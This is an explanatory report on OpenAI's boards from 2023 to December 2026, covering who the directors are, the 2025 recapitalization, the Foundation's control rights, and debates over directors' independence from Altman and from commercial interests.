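# OpenAI's board of directors since March 2024 and who governs the company

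## Who sits on OpenAI's boards and how they came to be there

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. Since a restructuring completed on 28 October 2025, known as the recapitalization, it has consisted of two main bodies, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Both bodies have the same mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity.

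The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have separate boards with nearly the same members. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time, and the overlap is meant to avoid fragmented governance. As of early December 2026, the Foundation's board has eleven members. Nine of them also vote on OpenAI Group's board. The other two, the AI researchers Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are non-voting observers there, who may attend meetings and receive board papers.

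Bret Taylor, a software executive, chairs both boards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sits on both. Altman and Adam D'Angelo are the only current directors who belonged to the board before November 2023.

### From the interim board to the present one

On 17 November 2023, the six-member board dismissed Altman, saying it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. Employees and investors pressed for his return, and the company reinstated him within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Greg Brockman, the former chair, returned to the company but not to its board.

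That left an interim board of three. Reuters' *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?* lists them as Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Taylor had also chaired Twitter's board. Summers was there for his ties to Wall Street and Washington, according to Metz (2025) in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*. D'Angelo, a director since 2018, was the fourth of those who had voted to remove Altman and the only member of the old board to remain.

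OpenAI first enlarged the board on 8 March 2024, after an outside law firm finished reviewing Altman's dismissal. It appointed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo and returned Altman to the board (OpenAI, 2024). The company described the three new members collectively as having led global organisations and dealt with complex regulation, with backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance.

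Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who ran product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she played a leading part in developing the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. She was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, from 2009 to 2014 and chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. She was on Pfizer's board when OpenAI appointed her. Seligman, a lawyer, clerked for Justice Thurgood Marshall at the US Supreme Court and became a litigation partner at Williams & Connolly in Washington, where her clients included Bill and Hillary Clinton. She then went to Sony, where she was general counsel, responsible for legal and compliance matters worldwide, and later president of Sony Entertainment. Simo had spent about a decade at Facebook, finally as head of its main app, and in March 2024 was chief executive and chair of Instacart, a grocery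 delivery company.

Altman himself had run Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies, before he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019.

After the March appointments, The Information wrote that the board's original "quirky group of academics and techies", some with ties to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources), had given way to people who knew corporate governance. It noted that Seligman had been through the 2014 cyberattack on Sony and that Simo had taken Instacart public in 2023. That description fits the board of that spring well. None of its seven members was an AI researcher, and four (Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann and Simo) had held senior posts at Facebook or sat on its board.

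The next two directors were specialists. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined on 13 June 2024. OpenAI chose him for his knowledge of cybersecurity and immediately put him on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board committee that reviews safety and security across OpenAI. Since leaving government, he has founded an institute for national defense and global security at Vanderbilt University, according to Inside Philanthropy's June 2026 profiles of the Foundation's directors.

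Kolter joined the board in August 2024. He runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety and robustness, meaning how well a model's behaviour holds up when someone deliberately tries to break it. OpenAI chose him for this expertise, and he was the first AI researcher on the board since Sutskever. He now chairs the SSC. When OpenAI Group got its own board in the October 2025 recapitalization, Kolter became an observer on it, while every other Foundation director received a vote.

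Adebayo Ogunlesi joined the board on 14 January 2025. He is the founding partner and chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that buys infrastructure such as airports and energy assets. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, acquired the firm in 2024. Ogunlesi led a global investment banking division from 2002 to 2004, and earlier practised law at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore. Like Seligman, he clerked for Thurgood Marshall. His infrastructure experience helps explain why OpenAI chose him at that point. In a message to staff in May 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had "become an infrastructure company" as well as a research laboratory and a maker of consumer products.

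No one else joined for eighteen months, until two bankers took seats on both boards in July 2026. David Vélez, a Colombian engineer and entrepreneur, founded Nubank in 2013 after finding banking in Brazil expensive and complicated. He is still its chairman and global chief executive. Nubank now has more than 135 million customers and conditional approval to set up a national bank in the United States. Vélez was previously the partner responsible for Latin America at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Robin Vince has been chief executive of BNY, an American financial services company more than 240 years old, since 2022. Before that, he spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, including as treasurer and chief risk officer.

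When the OpenAI Foundation announced the two appointments, it stressed that both men had led global institutions through technological change with disciplined governance and had experience of philanthropy. Taylor added that this would help as OpenAI served more businesses. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027, which the Foundation did not mention. The two explanations are compatible. A former chief risk officer who now runs a listed bank would be useful to any company preparing to sell shares to the public.

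Christiano is the newest member, having joined on 9 September 2026. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He also did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said he would add government experience and technical judgement, and that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He joined the SSC at the same time to support safety oversight, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026).

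At the recapitalization, OpenAI promised that within a year a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, with observer status at OpenAI Group. He took the observer's place as a newcomer seven weeks before the deadline, and everyone who had a vote on OpenAI Group's board kept it, though the promise is most naturally read as meaning that a sitting director would give one up.

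### Departures

Two of the directors named so far have since left, and Microsoft has given up its place in the room.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, was surprised by Altman's dismissal and pushed for a board seat afterward. It obtained one as a non-voting observer, which gave it access to meetings and papers, but gave up the seat with immediate effect on 9 July 2024. In its letter, Microsoft cited "significant progress" over the preceding eight months and confidence in the company's direction, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

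Simo's exit is harder to date. On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) published a message in which Altman told staff that she would become chief executive of Applications, a new post running the business and operational teams that bring OpenAI's research to users, and would report to him. He mentioned her year as a director but did not say whether she would remain one. She started on 18 August 2025, leading at least a third of the company, as Field (2025) reported in *Instacart’s former CEO is taking the reins*. By June 2026 she was no longer on OpenAI's list of directors. OpenAI seems never to have announced when she left the board or why. Her new job is the obvious reason, since a director who reports to the chief executive is badly placed to supervise him.

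She left that job too in July 2026, moving to a part-time advisory role after a chronic illness worsened during a medical leave, according to Stanciuc's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (2026). She was still advising the company in August, when Fortune published *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026).

Summers resigned on 19 November 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization. A US House committee had released his correspondence with the late sex offender Jeffrey Epstein from the papers of Epstein's estate. Two days before resigning, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of having stayed in contact with Epstein and would step back from public commitments. Metz reported that Summers gave up several other positions that week, including the chair of the Center for Global Development, and said leaving OpenAI was in line with his decision to step back.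 OpenAI said it respected his choice and thanked him for his contributions. Neither statement suggests a disagreement about OpenAI. Summers was the board's only economist, and none of the three people who have joined since has made economic policy.

### The directors in December 2026

The board appears not to have changed since September. The most recent board appointment on the OpenAI Foundation's list of announcements is Christiano's, and no resignation appears in press coverage from October to early December. The table shows when each person joined OpenAI's board, which meant the nonprofit's board until October 2025.

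| Director | Joined | Field | Foundation board | OpenAI Group board | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | Software business | Chair | Chair | – |
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Internet business | Director | Director | Member (named September 2024) |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined 8 March 2024 | Technology business; OpenAI's chief executive | Director | Director | – |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | 8 March 2024 | Medicine and philanthropy | Director | Director | – |
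| Nicole Seligman | 8 March 2024 | Law | Director | Director | Member (named September 2024) |
| Paul Nakasone | 13 June 2024 | Military and intelligence | Director | Director | Member |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | AI research | Director | Non-voting observer | Chair |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | 14 January 2025 | Infrastructure finance | Director | Director | – |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Banking | Director | Director | – |
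| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Banking | Director | Director | – |
| Paul Christiano | 9 September 2026 | AI research | Director | Non-voting observer | Member |

By main career, six of the eleven come from finance and business (Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince), two from AI research, and one each from law, government, and health and philanthropy. Some of these labels are debatable, since Ogunlesi trained and practised as a lawyer, Seligman ran a large part of Sony, and Christiano works for the government. Reclassifying any one of them would not change the totals much.

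The share of business people has hardly changed since March 2024, when it was four of seven, but the mix of industries has shifted. The four were all technology executives, and Summers provided the connection to Wall Street. Today three of the six are working financiers, and they are the only voting directors of OpenAI Group to have joined since Nakasone in June 2024.

Technical expertise has also returned, but only to the Foundation's board. Two of its eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano, are professional AI safety researchers; in March 2024 none were. People from business and finance hold six of the nine votes on OpenAI Group's board, and no AI researcher has a vote. Kolter and Christiano can follow what that board does, but any formal say they have over the company comes through the Foundation and its safety committee.

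## What the board decided in the restructuring and what powers it holds

OpenAI's nonprofit board managed the for-profit company directly until October 2025. The board spent most of a year deciding how much of that control to keep. It first proposed giving up nearly all of it, but in the end kept the right to choose the company's directors.

### How the plan changed

OpenAI published its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own a minority of its shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed to raise more money, and that investors at that scale wanted ordinary stock instead of the capped returns of the old structure. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and two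 advocacy groups, said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

The board could not carry out this plan on its own authority. In the United States, state attorneys general make sure that a charity's assets serve its purpose. For OpenAI, these were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of a possible conversion. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

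In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and had since started a competitor, offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the bid four days later, and Taylor said OpenAI was not for sale. The bid was still awkward because a charity that gives up control of a company has to get fair value for it, and press reports in January had put the stake the nonprofit would receive at about $30 billion, less than a third of Musk's offer. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report of 17 February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover.

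Opposition grew in April, when Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building it, and that removing nonprofit control would breach the nonprofit's duty to the public. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations separately petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and drop the caps on profits. OpenAI said it made the decision after conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. But ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), it told Bonta that its critics' April petition rested on "serious misconceptions".

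Accounts of who forced the change differ mainly in tone. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that nearly a year of "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general led to several changes and left OpenAI better off. Jennings's office wrote that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Not For Private Gain says the two "extracted" 20 concessions. In the Harvard legal study *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) say that OpenAI tried to curb the power of the people guarding its mission, but that its origins as a regulated nonprofit made this difficult.

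The attorneys general probably forced the main reversal. OpenAI needed capital in May as much as in December, and either attorney general could have gone to court to stop the transaction. But the February report suggests that the board also had its own reason to leave some voting rights with the nonprofit, since such rights protect the people in charge from a takeover.

OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October. On 27 October it accepted the conditions in California Attorney General Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025, "the California memorandum"), and he agreed not to object if the nonprofit's board approved. OpenAI says the board approved the terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection with similar conditions on 28 October, and the recapitalization closed that day.

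Taylor argued that the restructuring gave the Foundation a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, because its shares gain value as the company grows. He announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but said it still conflicted with the charitable mission.

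### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N common stock, which only the Foundation holds. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum omits the word "sole" for that power because other shareholders can remove directors too. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* mistakenly described both powers as the Foundation's alone.

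The Foundation can also veto certain changes. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

- change the article of its certificate of incorporation (its founding document) that states the mission;
- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell the company or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B common stock, for example to pay for acquisitions;
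- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation's Class N rights.

OpenAI Group's own board decides budgets, products and commercial partnerships, none of which are on this list. If the Foundation dislikes a decision, its main remedy is to replace the directors who made it. The exception is safety, where the SSC has a right of approval.

Dismissing the chief executive has been harder since October 2025, when the requirement changed from a simple majority of the nonprofit's board to two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. The source for this is *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), in which the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks summarizes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Eight of the nine voting directors are not employees, so a dismissal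 would now need six votes, and any three of the eight could keep Altman in office. The Foundation could replace those three, which would take the votes of six of its eleven directors if it decides by simple majority.

The California attorney general must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to its mission;
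- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock in some other way;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, but the notice gives it time to negotiate or sue. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board may also decide to give up its Class N stock altogether. That step is not named on the list, but it would presumably count as a change of control.

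Shareholders have no say over the Foundation's board, which chooses its own members. Fried and Reiter think this is risky for investors and possibly for the mission. Their main comparison is with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing to let independent directors protect its social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the agreement with the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the dispute that followed, and in 2022, against the directors' wishes, it gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling in Israel permanently.

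Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal in 2023, which nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors and ended with the most safety-minded researchers leaving to start possible competitors. Anthropic, a rival AI company, has a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of its shareholders remove the people who guard its mission. OpenAI's investors have no such power. Fried and Reiter accept that such guardians could also give in to investors, which is the more common worry. Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule, but they do show that people with the legal power to override investors may not get the result they want.

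### Who owns the company, and whom shareholders can remove

The Class N rights are separate from the Foundation's financial stake, which consists of ordinary stock. This 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

The percentages have probably changed since then, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, as Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated. The other estimates in the table use the same method, which reduces each earlier holding by about a seventh, and assume that Microsoft bought none of the new shares.

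| Holder | At closing, October 2025 | Estimate after March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | about 27% | about 23% |
| Employees, former employees and other investors | 47% | about 55% |

Under the certificate of incorporation, as Not For Private Gain describes it, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove a director, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation names the successors, so it would have refilled the first three seats before the other shareholders could remove a majority.

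Assuming one vote per share and full turnout, shareholders outside the Foundation could have removed a director at closing, since they held 74% of the shares and removal takes two-thirds. To block a removal, the Foundation, with 26%, would have needed allies holding just over 7.3%. On the estimate for March 2026, it would need about 11%. Microsoft's support would be enough in either case, because the remaining shareholders had only 47% at closing and have perhaps 55% now.

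However, equal voting is only an assumption. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the certificate authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series. Companies often give different classes of shares different voting rights. The exception for Class B stock in the California memorandum also suggests that this class has some vote on directors that other shares may lack.

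Not For Private Gain objects that shareholders could use the power to remove directors against those who put the mission first, but it concedes that a shareholder vote is much harder to organise than a vote of the Foundation's board. Given that difficulty and the annual limit, removal looks more useful for pressuring individual directors than for taking over the company.

### What the nonprofit gave up

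The Foundation is now more like a controlling shareholder than a manager. Not For Private Gain warned about this in May 2025. The old company's operating agreement put the charitable mission before everything else, while directors of a public benefit corporation would have no such primary duty unless its certificate imposed one. The final certificate imposes that duty on safety and security matters, but on other matters OpenAI Group's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

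The nonprofit also lost its separate right to govern AGI. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI technologies, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property excluded them, so OpenAI could have chosen not to commercialise AGI if that served humanity best. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI.

The nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the old company in 2023, but it was also entitled to all profits above investors' caps. In the restructuring, it exchanged that entitlement for a much larger ordinary stake and the warrant. The old entitlement might have been worth more if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, but as of November 2025 OpenAI had not disclosed enough about the caps or the warrant for outsiders to compare the nonprofit's old and new holdings.

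The attorneys general now oversee a nonprofit with less control over the business, but they have specific commitments to enforce. Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter.

### Would the Foundation keep control after a share offering?

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a public share offering in June 2026. According to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026), the company said it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner. Musk's lawsuit to undo the conversion had been one obstacle, but he lost it in May. The jury found he had sued too late, so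 the verdict did not settle whether the restructuring was proper.

As of September 2026, OpenAI had not confirmed that the Class N powers would survive a listing. Not For Private Gain called on it to do so, and found no amendments to OpenAI Group's certificate since the restructuring. Under the wording of the California memorandum, the powers should survive by default, because they last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock and no clause ends them when the company goes public. Weakening them would require the Foundation's consent and notice to the attorney general.

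The Foundation could still consent, and new investors might press it to do so if they disliked having no part in choosing directors. Investors have accepted similar terms at companies such as Meta, whose founder controls the vote, although a founder's wealth depends on the share price in a way that a charitable mission does not.

Even if the Class N rights stay intact, a share offering would dilute the Foundation's ordinary stake. If new shares made up 10% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's estimated 22.3% would fall to about 20%, and it would need allies holding more than 13% to block the removal of a director. Before OpenAI can sell shares to the public, it must publish a prospectus describing the voting rights of the stock on offer.

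## Whether the board is independent of Altman and of commercial interests

The Foundation's right to replace OpenAI Group's directors protects the mission only if the Foundation's own directors are willing to use it. OpenAI calls every director except Altman independent and argues that having the same people on both boards avoids fragmented governance. Not For Private Gain accepts that the attorneys general obtained real safeguards, but doubts that people who owe duties to both bodies can apply them consistently, even in good faith. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published in October 2026, similarly argues that directors who are also seeking higher valuations for OpenAI Group were never likely to put the nonprofit's mission first.

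These disputes concern independence from Altman and independence from commercial interests, and a director can have one without the other. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, but his company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer.

### The board and Altman

In December 2023 a special committee under Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. It looked at complaints that had reached the old board and other issues it identified. In March 2024 the committee recommended that the board endorse Altman's reinstatement. The board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman and made Altman a director again.

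OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the evidence behind them. According to the summary, the directors dismissed Altman because trust between him and them had broken down, not because they were worried about safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

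This leaves open whether Altman had misled the directors. In November 2023 they said publicly that he was not consistently candid with them. WilmerHale concluded that this statement accurately gave their reasons, which it could do without deciding whether they were right about him. Its finding that his conduct did not mandate removal also doesn't show that the board lacked good grounds to remove him, because very little obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive.

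Toner and McCauley criticised the outcome in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board of grave concerns about Altman, and that his return to the board and the departure of safety-focused staff were bad signs for OpenAI's ability to govern itself. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required Altman's replacement, and that they had found him forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company. Their opinion deserves some weight, since they had seen far more of the company than outsiders had. But directors cannot easily know what a chief executive has not told them, and the old board had complained that Altman kept things from it.

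Musk's lawsuit brought that complaint into court in the spring of 2026. In a video deposition, McCauley said that OpenAI's structure relied on its leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. She cited resistance to oversight, lies and worries that senior colleagues had raised, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with it. Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

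According to DW, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who considered Altman untrustworthy, then asked Altman whether he had misled people in business. Altman said he did not think so and called himself honest and trustworthy.

The jury also heard from Schizer, the Columbia law professor, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. He said that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it incomplete information or releases a model without a required safety review. He was answering on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, so his testimony does not establish what Altman did.

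The trial ended without a ruling on any of this. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not consider the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

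Most of the former directors' testimony is about the previous board, but it shows how much outside directors depend on the chief executive for information. The present board has the same problem. In March 2024 it set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, which could give directors information that management withholds. But the two-thirds rule adopted in 2025 makes it harder for directors to dismiss Altman over such information.

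There is little evidence of how the current directors behave when they disagree with Altman. The safety committee has delayed models, as Kolter testified at the trial, but there seems to be no publicly known case of the full board overruling Altman since his return. Boards usually keep such disagreements private, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence that the directors defer to him, but it also doesn't support OpenAI's view that they are independent of him.

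### Directors' outside business interests

The California memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or a manager, and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI Group's own board decides whether a director passes this second test, so the directors judge one another. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in November 2025 that they would apply the test too leniently. Boards of listed American companies make similar decisions. Stock exchange rules also exclude directors whose employers do more than a certain amount of business with the company, but the memorandum sets no such limit.

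Six of the ten people on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). All six are voting members of OpenAI Group's board. The table combines Not For Private Gain's list with the holdings described in the *OpenAI Report Card*, which relies partly on documents that emerged in Musk's lawsuit.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
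|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Shares in Helion Energy (about $1.7 billion), Retro Biosciences, the chipmaker Cerebras and other companies | OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras and has been in talks to buy power from Helion |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models and is one of its "Frontier Partners" |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; shares in Cerebras | Quora's Poe platform is a major customer; the Cerebras contract |
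| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | BNY is a customer |

A majority of the nine-member board is five, and only three voting directors are missing from the table: Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Nakasone. So OpenAI Group meets the requirement only if at least two of the five outside directors in the table count as independent. That is plausible, but it depends on a standard OpenAI has not explained. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially noncompliant on this condition and has asked it to publish the standard.

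The ties vary in importance. For a bank the size of BNY, OpenAI is one supplier among many. As customers, BNY and Nubank also want low prices, which OpenAI's shareholders do not. It would be hard to argue that these customer relationships alone compromise Vince or Vélez.

Taylor's position is more awkward because he chairs both boards while running Sierra, which builds its products with OpenAI's models. A change in OpenAI's prices or a delayed model could directly affect Sierra's business. Ogunlesi's firm profits when AI companies need more data centers, whether or not OpenAI is the tenant, which gives him a reason to favour rapid expansion. D'Angelo has the most direct conflict among the outside directors because he owns shares in Cerebras, and a purchase by OpenAI from Cerebras can increase his personal wealth.

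Kolter is not among the six. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, a security company whose natural customers are AI developers such as OpenAI. He has no vote on OpenAI Group's board, so he does not affect its majority, but the connection matters because he chairs the safety committee.

Altman's interests are much larger than anyone else's. He holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which describes a "pattern of self-dealing" by OpenAI's executives and directors. Owning shares in a supplier does not establish self-dealing without evidence that the owners influenced the deal or that OpenAI got worse terms because of them. The US House oversight committee has opened an investigation into the holdings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's dealings before OpenAI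 goes public.

OpenAI's main protection is its conflict of interest policy, which it says it strengthened in March 2024. The California memorandum also requires OpenAI Group to have three committees of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for compensation, and one for nominations and governance. Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not disclosed the policy's details or confirmed who sat on the committees.

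The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which the director stays out of the discussion and the vote. This can work well for a single contract, such as the one with Cerebras, but is much less practical when a director's interest involves most of the board's strategy. OpenAI could hardly ask Ogunlesi to stay out of every decision about data centers, since his knowledge of infrastructure is a large part of what he offers the board.

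### The same people on both boards

Eight of the Foundation's nine directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board when the recapitalization closed, and nine of eleven do today. As Foundation directors, they owe their loyalty to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is supposed to benefit, but on OpenAI Group's board they may also weigh shareholders' interests on anything except safety and security. On a commercial question, they might therefore have to vote differently on each board.

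Not For Private Gain gives two recent examples of how the interests of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group can diverge. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing through their businesses, which raises the question of whether OpenAI Group should have paid too. In July the press reported that OpenAI had proposed that several AI companies give the US government a 5% stake. OpenAI has not said whether it would contribute new shares, which would dilute every shareholder, or existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, OpenAI's other investors would lose nothing.

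In both cases, a Foundation with its own directors would have reason to bargain with the company, but the present directors would largely be bargaining with themselves. The same is true of the agreement that requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation staff, technology and other support free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, but most of its members are also responsible for OpenAI Group's costs.

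Schizer made the broader criticism at the trial that the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's 2023 investment and again in the recapitalization, without adequately evaluating what it received in return. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the Foundation's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money, the Piedmont Exedra reported. The lawyer's question does not really address the criticism, since a charity can be very rich and still have accepted too little.

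The California memorandum deals with the overlap mainly through training. Directors who serve on both boards must attend a yearly course on their duties to each, so that they put the mission ahead of "private or other interests". OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer gives the course with outside lawyers. The course may help directors notice when their duties conflict, but it cannot resolve whose side they should take when the Foundation and OpenAI Group negotiate. A lawyer who worked only for the Foundation would be more useful in a negotiation, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the Foundation's board has one.

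A reasonable argument for sharing directors is that directors of OpenAI Group see its plans and budgets themselves, and McCauley's testimony suggests that a board cut off from the business cannot supervise it. But a director does not need a vote at the company to get this information, since Kolter already receives it as an observer.

The overlap also weakens the Foundation's main power. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four shared directors to remove anyone from OpenAI Group's board, and that person would probably serve with those four on both boards. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the shared directors were loyal primarily to OpenAI Group, the power to appoint and remove directors would do little for the mission and would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

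However, fully separate boards would not remove commercial pressure. Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI Group's stock, and its warrant has value only if the share price rises steeply. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the Foundation to favour speed where caution would serve the public better, even in decisions about releasing models. A director with no other connection to the company would still have this incentive, because a higher share price gives the Foundation more to spend on its charitable work.

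### The second Foundation-only director

Both attorneys general wanted at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board by 28 October 2026, but they worded the condition differently. The Delaware Department of Justice requires that at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Kolter and Christiano appear to meet that requirement.

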